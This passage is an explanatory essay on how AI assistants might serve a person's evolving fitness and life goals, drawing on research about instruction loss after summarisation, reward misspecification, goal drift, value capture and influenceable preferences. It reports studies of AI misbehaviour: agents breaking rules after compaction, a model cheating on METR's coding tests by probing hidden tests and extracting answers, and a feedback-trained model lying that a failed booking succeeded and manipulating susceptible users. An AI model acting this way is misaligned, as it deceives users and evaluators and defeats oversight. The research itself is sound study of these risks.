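Salle and colleagues attribute this to where the information is kept. An agent can reread its files to see what it was building, but the rules exist only in the conversation. They found the same pattern in 44 coding sessions with real users. Summaries lost 6 per cent of the instructions about what to build, 36 per cent of those about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. Similarly, the office worker's training sessions would stay in her calendar, but "keep Thursdays free for my parents" might exist only in a conversation from January. If later summaries dropped that instruction, the agent could schedule a run on a Thursday evening.

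In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether agents behave differently when a rule is lost from their record of the task. He gave seven models rules such as a spending limit of $100, then asked for something that would break them. With the full record in view, no model broke a rule. After one deliberately severe compaction of the record into a summary, they broke rules in 30 per cent of runs. In 81 runs that three other models checked, agents never broke a rule that had survived the summary, but they broke 40 per cent of those that hadn't. Compaction increased violations of company-specific rules far more than violations of rules against things like revealing personal data, which models tend to follow without being told. A rule about Thursdays is like the spending limit, because a model wouldn't tend to follow it without being told.

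Chen also found that simply copying the rule word for word into the record after every compaction brought violations back to zero. But somebody still has to choose which sentences to copy. "Keep Thursdays free" is an obvious choice, but a remark in March that late classes spoil her sleep could easily be mistaken for small talk.

Developers can also train agents to write better summaries, but *RECAP* (2026) points out that the training signal is usually only whether the whole task succeeded. The effect of one summary depends on everything the agent does afterwards, so training agents to summarize is another credit-assignment problem.

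### Means treated as ends

Suppose the office worker does knee exercises every morning instead of staying in bed. She may enjoy them, or she may dislike them and do them only so that she can walk in the hills. An assistant that mistakes a means (an *instrumental* goal) for something she wants in itself (a *terminal* goal) may help her with the exercises but never help her walk in the hills.

How much an error in the reward function matters depends on how long the task lasts. Suppose finishing is worth 10 points, once, and the reward function wrongly gives 0.1 points for each day of useful preparation. Over 30 days preparation earns 3 points, so finishing is better. At 100 days the two are equal, and over a year preparation earns 36.5 points. If there is a deadline, the agent scores highest by preparing until the last moment and then finishing, but without one it can go on preparing forever.

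Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study this problem in a model with three states. In the common state, the agent gets no reward, and each day it has only a small chance, ε, of leaving, even if it tries. Leaving takes it to the instrumental goal, where it gets a reward of −1 for each day it stays. From there it can move to the terminal goal, which gives a reward of M, and then it returns to the common state. The person wants the highest average reward per day over an unlimited time.

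For example, suppose the terminal goal is a hill walk with old friends, worth 20, and the instrumental goal is a day of knee exercises. On an ordinary day there is a 1 per cent chance that a walk becomes possible. A full round takes 102 days on average: 100 ordinary days, one of exercises and one of walking. It earns 19, or about 0.186 a day.

Suppose the proxy gives a day of exercises +0.2 instead of −1. A full round scores 20.2 on the proxy, or 0.198 a day, but exercising every day scores 0.2 a day. An agent that maximises the proxy will therefore keep her exercising and never let her go on the walk. Her true reward is then −1 a day, the worst result possible in this model.

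Marklund and colleagues describe the error as mixing up reward and *value*. The reward of a state is what it is worth in itself, and its value also counts what it leads to. In this example a day of exercises has a value about 18.6 higher than an ordinary day's, because a walk follows. They consider proxies of the form

(1 − β) × reward + β × value,

where β is the degree of confusion. With the numbers above, a β of just over 0.06 is enough to trap the agent. Their Theorem 1 says that for any fixed minimum β above zero, however small, the agent gets stuck at the instrumental goal if M is large enough and ε small enough.

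Ordinary preference learning can produce this confusion. People comparing two short stretches of behaviour tend to consider where each one leads, but the standard method assumes they judge only what happens within it. Theorem 2 shows that if they compare single steps from the same starting point, and unlimited data connect all the states, the learned reward function equals the value function apart from a constant. The exercises then score almost as highly as the walk, and Theorem 3 shows that the agent gets stuck even if M is only slightly above 1. With longer stretches, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

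Theorem 1 has been proved only for the three-state model. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble when the most rewarding states can't be reached often and some state that leads to them is easy to repeat but unrewarding in itself. They cite a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues in which an agent was trained to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* using a learned reward function. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung.

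Their more worrying example is a hypothetical AI therapist treating obsessive handwashing. A therapist may ask a patient to resist the urge for a minute, then for longer and longer. An AI that has learned to value the one-minute successes could keep producing them without ever extending the time, especially since a cured patient would earn it no further score. The company would presumably notice and correct this, but the AI might then settle on another intermediate step.

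The second condition limits how far this applies to the office worker. If the assistant gets stuck on dance classes that she enjoys, she loses relatively little, because the classes are part of what she wants. Stretching routines, fitness assessments and revised plans are riskier, because an assistant can produce them every week even if she never moves more easily.

Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that when the true reward is available, developers can add rewards for progress without changing which policy is best. Roughly, the agent earns points for moving forward and loses them for moving back, so it gains nothing by staying at an intermediate step. This doesn't solve the problem for preference learning, where developers don't have the true reward and the function they learn already mixes progress with value.

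### Experiments on goal drift

A language-model agent can also move away from its original goal over time, even when that goal was stated plainly. This tendency is called *goal drift*. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested four models from 2024 in a simulated investment firm. Each model managed a portfolio with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. It then received emails and news stories that pushed it towards the other aim. The researchers scored drift from 0 (none) to 1.

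Over 30 simulated quarters, models given a simple instruction to maximise profits drifted by 0.51 to 0.93. A stronger instruction to ignore emissions completely reduced the drift considerably.

Temporary subgoals caused more trouble. In another test, the agent had to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profits, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet held to its goal almost perfectly after 64 steps, a transcript of over 90,000 tokens. The models failed to sell old polluting shares more often than they bought new ones. Similarly, an assistant might stop adding extra walks once the office worker's charity route is over, but leave the existing ones in her calendar.

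Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift by replacing the profit-chasing phase with meaningless text of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main cause. They suspect the agents were imitating the pattern of their own earlier actions, but call the evidence only suggestive.

Newer models do better on the same task. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inherited Goal Drift* that practically none of the newer models they tested, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed more than negligible drift over 30 steps. But when these models took over a portfolio from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently recovered. When the record they inherited included a long period spent on a temporary subgoal, only GPT-5.1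 did. Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the shares they had inherited. The models recovered more easily in a simulated emergency room, where the task was simpler.

Agents sometimes drift from an instruction because it conflicts with what they have learned to value. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 requests in a row and an instruction to follow throughout. When the instruction favoured speed over a security check, but comments in the code favoured the check, GPT-5 mini was breaking the instruction in all ten runs by the ninth request. It showed no such drift when the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke either instruction, though both drifted in other tests. Similarly,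 an assistant asked to push someone hard might gradually ease off if its training has made it cautious about injuries, and whether that is a fault would depend on the person's actual risk of injury.

All these runs are short compared with a year of help. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), agents manage a simulated vending-machine business in runs of over 20 million tokens. According to the summary in *The Horizon Gap* (2026), capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of errors and rarely recovered. These breakdowns showed no clear link to the context window filling up, so better summaries alone probably wouldn't prevent them.

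### Working for the score

An agent can also remember its instructions but try to pass the test instead of following them. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, tried to measure the *50 per cent time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. This differs from the delay before outcomes arrive. The test used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

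METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, its trial submissions included hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's abilities depended mostly on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating.

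| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. For several of the informative long tasks, every attempt involved cheating, so excluding the cheating attempts left no data.

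This is good evidence that a capable agent on a long task may pursue the score instead of the goal, as Goodhart's law suggests. It is weaker evidence that the task's length causes the problem. METR thinks prompts and the wording of tasks also affect how often models cheat. In Salle and colleagues' runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so the agents still had the rules in their context when they started cheating.

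### Aims with no checkable end

Each of these experiments checked the agent against a definite standard. Arike and colleagues could count the money in polluting shares, and METR could compare a submission with the rules of the task. Such tests can show that an agent abandoned an instruction, and the comparison between older and newer models suggests that developers can make this rarer on such tasks. The newest models in the drift experiments date from 2025, and the tests usually offered a choice between only two aims.

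The office worker's goal has no such standard. Suppose that by September her assistant is scheduling more dancing and less walking than in January. It may have lost part of what she said, or it may have learned from her reactions that dancing suits her better. Counting the hours wouldn't show which happened. There is also no final test for her to pass, so an assistant that keeps her busy with preparation might look conscientious for years.

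*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one proposed remedy for drift, which is to train a separate agent to supervise the ones doing the work and steer them back to the overall goal. But the supervisor needs to know the goal too, and if it has only "healthy and fit" to go on, it faces the same problem as the assistant.

A more modest check would be to give a fresh copy of the assistant the full record of what the office worker has said, ask it to plan next week, and compare its plan with the current one. If the new plan leaves Thursday free and the current one doesn't, she can see that the current plan has lost something. If the plans differ in how much she should dance, she would have to say which is closer to what she wants, and her answer in September may differ from the one she would have given in January.

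## How does a person come to adopt the proxy as their own goal?

By September the office worker may want to dance more and walk less because she has discovered that dancing suits her. But months of daily scores can also change what a person wants. If her phone has shown her a step count every evening since January, she may now want a high step count for its own sake. Nguyen calls this value capture.

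In his account it has three conditions. First, a person has values that are rich, subtle or only half formed. Second, she lives in a larger setting, often an institution, that offers an explicit version of one of these values, usually simplified, standardised or expressed as a number. Third, that version dominates her reasoning in that part of her life, and she adopts it without changing it. Unlike a machine, which has to be given its proxy by developers, a person can adopt one by herself, and often does so gladly.

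Many ordinary uses of metrics don't meet the last condition. Nguyen imagines a student who wants to work on immigration reform and looks for a highly ranked law school because rank will bring her influence. She would accept a lower-ranked school that taught her more about activism, so she isn't captured.

### Capture and controlled use

Value capture may replace a value or stop one from forming. The office worker had a fair idea in January of what she wanted, so if she ends the year caring only about steps, the step count has replaced her original goal. Her sedentary neighbour has never considered what exercise might do for him. If he buys a step counter and decides that fitness means 10,000 steps a day, he has taken what Nguyen calls a shortcut and avoided the slow and sometimes painful work of finding out.

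Cases also differ in how much changes. In wholesale capture, a person describes her value differently from before. In *application capture*, she describes it in the same words but now uses the metric to judge whether she has lived up to it. Nguyen's example is an academic who would say throughout his career that he cares about truth and wisdom, but who judges each article by its citations and the rank of the journal, and writes more articles like the ones that did well.

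By contrast, a person who uses a proxy in a controlled way keeps checking the step count against her fuller goal, and may drop the count or add other targets.

| | What she says she wants | How she judges her progress | What she does when her knee hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled use | To feel good in her body | By steps from day to day, and by how her body feels every few months | Rests, and perhaps changes the target |
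| Application capture | To feel good in her body | By steps | Walks, believing that she is looking after herself |
| Wholesale capture | 10,000 steps a day | By steps | Walks |

On most days these three people would behave the same way. Application capture is especially hard for an AI assistant to detect. If the assistant infers her goal from her behaviour, it will conclude that she wants steps. If it asks her, she will give the same answer as in January, and the assistant may not notice that her choices no longer fit it.

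### Law schools and national rankings

Nguyen's main evidence comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied what happened when the magazine *US News and World Report* began ranking American law schools. Before the rankings, applicants read about schools, visited them and talked to people. Some schools' missions favoured academic research, while others favoured corporate law or service to poor communities nearby, so choosing between them often made applicants consider what they wanted from a legal career.

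Espeland and Sauder followed applicants' online discussions and found that once the rankings appeared, they dominated most of these applicants' choice of school. The rankings depend mostly on new students' grades and test scores and on graduates' employment. A school that put its effort into local communities fell in the rankings and quickly lost donations and applicants, and most schools eventually gave up their distinctive missions.

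Nguyen suggests that administrators may have kept their own values and given in to pressure, but that most students seemed to care about rank for its own sake. The claim about students is harder to establish, because a student who wants a high rank to impress employers will write much the same posts as one who just wants to attend the "best" school. Nguyen accepts that some students were responding to employers.

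His other main example is less open to this doubt. The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, the committee behind it also warned in a long report that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became intensely concerned with their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it. They may still have wanted the prestige. The case suggests that groups can be captured as well as individuals, and that warning people about a number gives little protection.

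Numbers may attract people partly because they are easy to take in. Psychologists have found that people are more inclined to believe a claim they can process easily, even when the ease comes only from a clearer typeface. Nguyen adds that a clear target brings some of the pleasure of a game, because a player always knows what to do and how well she is doing. A clear target is also easier to explain to other people, who understand "I did 12,000 steps" at once but may not understand why someone loves a particular kind of dancing.

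### Why choosing it doesn't make it harmless

People often agree to value capture, so Nguyen needs to explain what could be wrong with it. An earlier version of his paper argued that capture violates autonomy. He dropped that argument because everyone gets many of their values from other people, and it is hard to say which influences count as violations. He now focuses on how well a value fits the person who holds it.

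Nguyen adjusted his goal in climbing, but someone who adopts a metric unchanged can't adjust it when it makes her bored or miserable. Consenting to such a metric is like accepting a phone's licence agreement, which the user can take or refuse as a whole but can't edit.

He also thinks that better metrics wouldn't solve the problem, because large institutions need uniform measures, and a uniform measure is a poor fit for any one person. He draws on the historian Theodore Porter to explain this. People in England once measured land in hides, a hide being enough land to support an average family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, so only someone who knew the area could say how much land made one. An acre is the same size everywhere. Distant officials need a unit they can add up, however good their intentions, but they can't tell from a total in acres how many families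 the land will feed.

### Weak will, cooperation and borrowed values

Many people buy a step counter because they know they won't exercise without one. They want the score to motivate them, and it often does. Nguyen claims only that value capture is a trade-off, and that people see its benefits more clearly than its drawbacks.

A defender of capture could add that controlled use loses the motivation that capture provides, because someone who may drop her target whenever she likes will probably drop it on the first rainy evening. She can guard against this by setting a review date, such as the end of March, and treating the target as binding until then.

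People also adopt goals when they play games. In *The Score*, a 99% Invisible podcast episode about his 2026 book of the same name, Nguyen describes *striving play*, in which someone takes on the desire to win for the sake of the struggle and gives it up when the game ends. He gets bored within a minute when he is alone beside a river, but he can concentrate for hours when he is fly fishing. The score does no harm because he can stop playing.

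Stopping is harder at work, where people who ignore their performance targets may lose their jobs. There, he suggests keeping some ironic distance from the targets. Someone can want subscribers because she needs them to communicate, and be willing to lose some when keeping them would get in the way of communicating. The office worker can take off her step counter, so it is closer to a game than to a job. The objection from weak will therefore holds in her case, as long as she keeps to the review date.

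Clear targets also help people cooperate. Nguyen gives a slightly fictionalised account of a campaign to defend the humanities at his university. The group decided to push for 5 per cent more faculty posts and a 20 per cent rise in the representation of people of colour. He would have liked to include creativity, but a changing set of representatives couldn't have tracked it over the years. The members chose these targets themselves, but the targets were still much simpler than what they cared about. Nguyen uses the term *value swamping* for cases where jointly made targets like these come to dominate a member's own reasoning.

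He proposes *value federalism*, modeled on countries that make some laws nationally and others locally. He thinks a common target is worth its drawbacks when the aim is to cut emissions or vaccinate a population. In the book he also credits metrics with exposing bias and corruption in New York's police. Officers later learned to improve their figures by discouraging people from reporting crimes. He says he learned this story from the television series *The Wire*. He sees much less benefit in everyone wanting the same thing from exercise. That seems right for the office worker, whose friends can go dancing with her without sharing her idea of fitness.

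The remaining objection is that people normally borrow values, for example from their parents or their religion. Nguyen agrees, but says that people usually treat a borrowed value as a starting point and adapt it. For example, a friend taught him to love jazz by sharing the thrill she found in live improvisation. He suspects she would have been disappointed if, ten years later, he had valued exactly the same things in jazz as she did.

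This reply assumes people can learn what suits them by attending to their own experience, and sometimes they can't. A patient can't feel whether her doctor's blood-pressure target is right for her. The knee exercises that bore the office worker may be what lets her walk in the hills. In such cases, a person may do better with a standard she adopts unchanged than with one she adjusts by following her interest. Since Nguyen's argument is about how well people's lives go, it has to allow for these exceptions.

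### A summary made to measure

Unlike a step counter, an AI assistant doesn't have to apply the same rule to everyone who uses it. Suppose that in February the assistant writes a summary of the office worker's goal, which is to move with ease, rest without feeling lazy and stay close to her friends. Every Sunday it reports how well her week matched the summary.

On Nguyen's account, her summary should be much less harmful than a step count. Nobody needs to add it to anyone else's, so it can depend on things that only she can judge. Nguyen exercises every day until he gets a pleasant, warm, cheerful feeling, a rule that works for him but that no institution could use. An assistant could follow such a rule by asking her whether the feeling came, which in Porter's terms would be measuring in hides. She could also rewrite the summary, but she can't change how her phone counts steps.

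Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, makes a related case for AI advisers that learn a user's own values instead of following a fixed creed. An adviser committed to utilitarianism would answer all of a user's doubts with more arguments for utilitarianism, while a personalised adviser could take those doubts as a sign that the user was developing.

When a proxy fits a goal well, people have one less reason to check it. Steps are so obviously different from health that a sore knee or a cancelled dinner may remind the office worker of the gap, but a summary in her own words will remind her less often. She may also believe the summary because it is easy to read, just as people trust a clear typeface, or because it flatters her, as happened with some users of Tempo.

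The summary may also be less personal than it looks, because the same model writes summaries for millions of people and brings its own values to them. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) identified 3,307 values that older Claude models had stated or shown in real conversations. An assistant that underrated tradition, like the one Yun and colleagues studied, might leave Thursday dinners with her parents out of the summary. It could make similar omissions for many other users, and each would see only their own summary, which would seem personal.

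Nguyen's definition may not cover this case. The assistant has fitted the summary to the office worker, but she has adopted it without adjusting it herself. It may suit her well at first. The harm would come later, once she had changed and the summary hadn't, or once an early mistake had gone uncorrected for months. The most likely form seems to be application capture, where she would still describe her goal in the old words but let the assistant decide each Sunday whether she had met it.

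To guard against such "value hijacking", Lang proposes that the adviser reason with the user and leave the decision to her. It should also confront her with differences between what she says she values, what she aspires to and what she does. For example, the adviser could point out that she has cancelled two dinners this month to go walking, and ask whether she meant to. It could also ask her how the week went before giving its own view. Lang defends this design with philosophical arguments but doesn't test it. The history of the Human Development Index suggests that a note that "this summary may be incomplete" would achieve much less.

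### What people hand over in real conversations

The best evidence of how people use assistants for questions of value comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, the researchers used language models to read them. A small model screened out conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest.

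One of the study's ratings was for *value judgment distortion potential*, the risk that the AI's values override the user's because she lets it make her moral judgements. A conversation scored "none" if the AI helped the user clarify her own values, and "mild" if she sometimes asked its opinion but decided for herself. It scored "moderate" if she regularly relied on the AI to tell her what was right, and "severe" if she did so systematically, for instance by saying that she trusted only its ethical guidance.

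According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the mild level occurred in about one conversation in 70, the moderate level in one in 210 and the severe level in one in 2,100. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have nearly 48,000 severe cases daily. The study also rated the potential for false beliefs and for actions that don't reflect the user's values. At least one of the three ratings reached the moderate level in roughly 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5 per cent of those about health, but in under 1 per cent of those about software. The office worker's assistant would mostly deal with the riskier subjects.

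These rates are approximate. Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95 per cent of Opus's ratings were within one level of those given by human raters. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since "moderate" and "severe" count as agreement even though one is ten times as common as the other. The data also come from a single company's product.

Users themselves usually asked for the judgements, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and rarely argued with the answers. Anthropic concludes that people voluntarily gave up their judgement and that Claude went along with it when it should have redirected them. This fits Nguyen's view that people often consent to capture.

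In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Sharma and colleagues then tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, using 360 invented prompts that tempted an AI to take over a decision. Picking the answers it scored highest did not much change how often the AI took over. Training on that reward model alone therefore probably wouldn't teach an assistant to leave such decisions to the user.

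None of this shows that anyone's values changed. In the main sample, Sharma and colleagues found no conversation in which a user had visibly made a value judgement that wasn't her own. But they looked for signs such as regret, and could see only one conversation at a time. A person who has fully adopted an assistant's criteria has no reason to express regret, so this method would miss the most complete cases. They did find users who had adopted false beliefs with the AI's encouragement, and most of those users kept the beliefs.

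The study also measured something narrower than value capture. The most common requests were for verdicts on other people, such as whether a partner was manipulative. Someone can ask for such a verdict without adopting a new standard for her life, and Sharma and colleagues stress that deferring to an adviser isn't harmful in itself. She might still learn a standard from repeated verdicts, much as a student learns from years of grades what counts as good work.

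To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people for months, as Sharma and colleagues recommend. They could ask users in January what makes a week good, ask again in December, and check whether the answers had moved towards the assistant's wording. Some users' answers would have moved because the assistant had described their goal better than they could. On Nguyen's account, these users would differ from captured users because they had tried the description out and changed the parts that didn't fit.

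## Which goal should an AI serve when the person's goal changes?

The office worker has never climbed. If her assistant asks in January what she wants from climbing, she will probably say exercise. A year later she may care mostly about climbing elegantly, as Nguyen came to, and see the exercise as a side effect. If the assistant had held her to her January answer, it might have sent her to a treadmill instead of a climbing wall.

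### Goals people form by pursuing them

The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this kind of learning *aspiration*. In her book *Aspiration* (2018), she discusses a student who takes a music class to learn to appreciate classical music. The student can't fully say what is good about the music; if she could, she would hardly need the class. She still has what Callard calls a *proleptic* reason to attend, which rests partly on what she already cares about and partly on a value she expects to understand better later. The office worker might likewise start climbing because a friend loves it, while suspecting that there is more to it than her friend's company. She regards her idea of the goal as incomplete, whereas someone undergoing value capture accepts the metric as it stands.

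L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) concerns choices that change a person in ways she can't foresee, such as having a first child. Until she has one, she can't know what it will be like for her, and having one may change what she cares about most. She therefore can't compare the two futures by imagining how much she would value each. Paul suggests she can instead ask whether she wants to discover who she would become. Callard thinks people mostly make such changes through long effort rather than in a single decision, which seems a better description of learning to climb.

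John Dewey held a related view of goals in general. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) summarises his view that goals emerge during action as provisional "ends-in-view", which people adjust in response to the results. The paper also reviews experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their first preference was weak. If the assistant first suggests dancing and the office worker accepts, that alone may make her like dancing a little more.

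### A reward function for each state of mind

Engineers often model an AI's task as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and one reward function that scores each step. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends this to a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* by adding the person's *cognitive state*, θ, which covers anything that affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the world, so the AI can change the standard by which the person judges its actions.

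One of their examples has an AI personal trainer and a user called Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. At each step the trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. Diana's scores depend on her state:

| | Nudge | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Tired Diana | −100 | 10 |
| Energised Diana | 100 | −100 |

Each Diana applies her scores to every step, including steps when she would be in the other state. Energised Diana wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired, although she knows she won't want to be nudged then.

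Suppose the trainer plans three steps and Diana starts out tired. If each step counts as she would score it at the time, nudging her throughout earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and leaving her alone earns 30. If she scores all three steps as she would when tired, nudging earns −300. If she scores them as she would at the end, when nudging has left her energised, it earns 300.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what the AI should optimise:

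| Notion | Whose scores count | What the trainer does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Diana's at each step | Nudges |
| Final reward | Diana's at the end | Nudges |
| Initial reward | Diana's at the start | Leaves her alone |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the AI | Leaves her alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Diana's at each step, but the AI may not alter how her scores develop | Leaves her alone |
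| Myopic reward | Diana's now, looking one step ahead | Leaves her alone while she is tired |
| Privileged reward | Those of the Diana whom the designer considers right | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | Those of every Diana she could become | Leaves her alone |

ParetoUD allows only policies that every possible Diana rates at least as highly as having no trainer. Among these, it picks one for which no alternative is rated higher by one Diana without being rated lower by another. Any nudge lowers tired Diana's rating, so the trainer can do nothing. For the same reason, an assistant following this rule couldn't start the office worker on climbing if she now rated a year with climbing below a year without it, however much she would come to love it.

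Carroll and colleagues give the same numbers to Diana and to a man called Bob, whose AI can expose him to conspiracy theories. Bob hates the idea beforehand but wants more of the theories afterwards. Any rule that uses only these numbers must treat Bob and Diana alike, so if it favours nudging Diana, which may seem the better answer, it also favours exposing Bob. One can object that the numbers omit something important, such as whether the theories are true. Carroll and colleagues accept that the description is incomplete, but doubt that designers could collect everything relevant in practice.

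Adding up the scores of different selves is also questionable. If tired Diana had scored each nudge −1,000, the real-time total would have favoured leaving her alone. Energised Diana could then have raised her own scores, and neither self would have had a reason to stop.

The paper concludes that designers face a trade-off. They can limit an AI to changes that every version of the person would welcome, which may leave it doing almost nothing, or they can judge which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong. The paper's examples are tiny, and it assumes that the AI knows every reward function and that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning. But more realistic assumptions would probably make the choice harder.

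### How training can reward influence or prevent change

Existing methods already favour a person's goals at one time over their goals at another, usually without anyone saying so. A recommender system that maximises total clicks uses something close to real-time reward, because each click depends on the user's preferences at that moment. Standard RLHF resembles final reward, because raters judge an answer after it may have persuaded them. Developers who learn a person's reward function once and then train an AI to maximise it over long interactions use something close to initial reward.

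Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, an AI maximising real-time reward does best by influencing the person if it plans far enough ahead. The person has two possible cognitive states, and some action moves her permanently from the first to the second. If her average score can be higher in the second state than it could ever be in the first, the gain from changing her eventually outweighs any initial loss, however strongly she objects at the time. Planning over fewer steps removes this incentive but can create others. Clickbait attracts a click today but erodes the user's trust later, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

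Maximising initial reward causes the opposite problem, which they call *reward lock-in*, in which the AI keeps using the reward function the person had when the developers learned it. They illustrate this with a cooking game in which doing a task makes the player enjoy it more. If she likes only delivering finished soups, a robot that maximises her initial reward would stop her from putting a single onion in a pot, because she might come to enjoy that task too. An assistant could similarly keep the office worker away from climbing walls because she said in January that she liked walking. Updating its model of her every few months might not help, since she would still say that she liked walking.

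Serving someone's initial goal can also make them stop wanting it. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life if he had it. An AI that maximises his initial reward makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though by then he wants to stop.

In this theory, "influence" means any departure from how the person's reward function would have developed without the AI. A good climbing instructor has influence in this sense, so an incentive to influence people is a reason to examine a system but doesn't prove it harmful.

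### Experiments with user feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested whether such behaviour appears in practice. The study repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the booking tool failed when the model tried to book a ticket. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, or to suggest they might not want to travel because of the weather. In another task, users wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation gave those who tried it a good experience, which raised their later ratings, so the model learned to leave out the dangers.

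When only 2 per cent of the users in therapy-like conversations rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise and target them using hints in their background, and treated the others properly. Mixing safety examples into the training improved scores on safety tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Having another model filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

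This shows that training can teach a model to influence the source of its reward, but it is weaker evidence that a model can learn to change people's goals. The therapy users already wanted to do the harmful thing, and the model only encouraged them. The booking users still wanted a ticket. Only the task about trying something harmful came close to giving someone a new goal, and Williams and colleagues call its set-up unrealistic.

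*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) found similar targeting when the user's type was visible to the model. When the type was hidden, which the paper calls the default in training for empathetic conversation, the model became readier to endorse everyone's behaviour, though it could still distinguish users who were at fault from those who weren't. This happened even with users who explicitly asked for the opposite, so the office worker couldn't rely on telling such a model not to flatter her.

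Simulated users are an imperfect guide to real ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared the two and found that the simulated users were more sycophantic, more interested in a relationship with the AI, and more similar to one another. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which trained models to win over simulated audiences, suggests that real people might punish invented claims because they can check them elsewhere.

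Evidence from a chatbot in commercial use is less reassuring. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) concludes that predicted thumbs-up ratings were unsuitable as a direct training target. Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and rewarded the final answer instead, so long answers got higher predicted ratings than questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and compliments, so flattery raised the predicted ratings too. The developers kept the predictions as one extra score for ranking candidate answers. A model trained on such ratings might well stop asking the office worker what she wants, but it is still unknown whether it would change what she wants over a year.

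### Rules for how preferences may change

Kanwal and Tran think ParetoUD would recommend inaction too often to be useful. They see influence as unavoidable and want designers to govern it. In their model, preferences have layers: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of a person's identity, and abstract values. The AI estimates what would improve the person's well-being and acts on that estimate within five limits, which they call *meta-preferences*:

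- It should not create too much conflict between the layers, for example by pursuing fitness at the cost of friendships the fitness was meant to support.
- The person should endorse the course of events when she looks back.
- Her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone.
- Her factual beliefs should not become less accurate.
- When the AI is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

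They write the third limit as a budget:

Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B,

where Δ(t) is the distance at time t between her expected preferences with the AI and those under a baseline, such as no AI or a human tutor. A separate limit caps Δ at any one time.

The budget can permit a brief obsession but forbid a modest lasting interest. Suppose the assistant raises the office worker's liking for dancing by two points on a ten-point scale, and the change lasts 40 weeks. That uses 80 units. A craze that raises it by eight points for five weeks uses only 40. With a budget of 50 and a cap loose enough to allow the craze, the rule permits only the craze. Aspiration is supposed to produce lasting change, so a better rule would probably measure how fast her preferences move, or count a change once rather than every week it lasts.

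Kanwal and Tran present the scheme as a starting point. They leave open how to measure distance, how large the budget should be and which baseline to use, and they don't claim their five limits are the only correct ones. They also acknowledge that a person's life without the AI is a poor baseline when that life includes addiction or discrimination. Someone would still have to decide which changes count as improvements.

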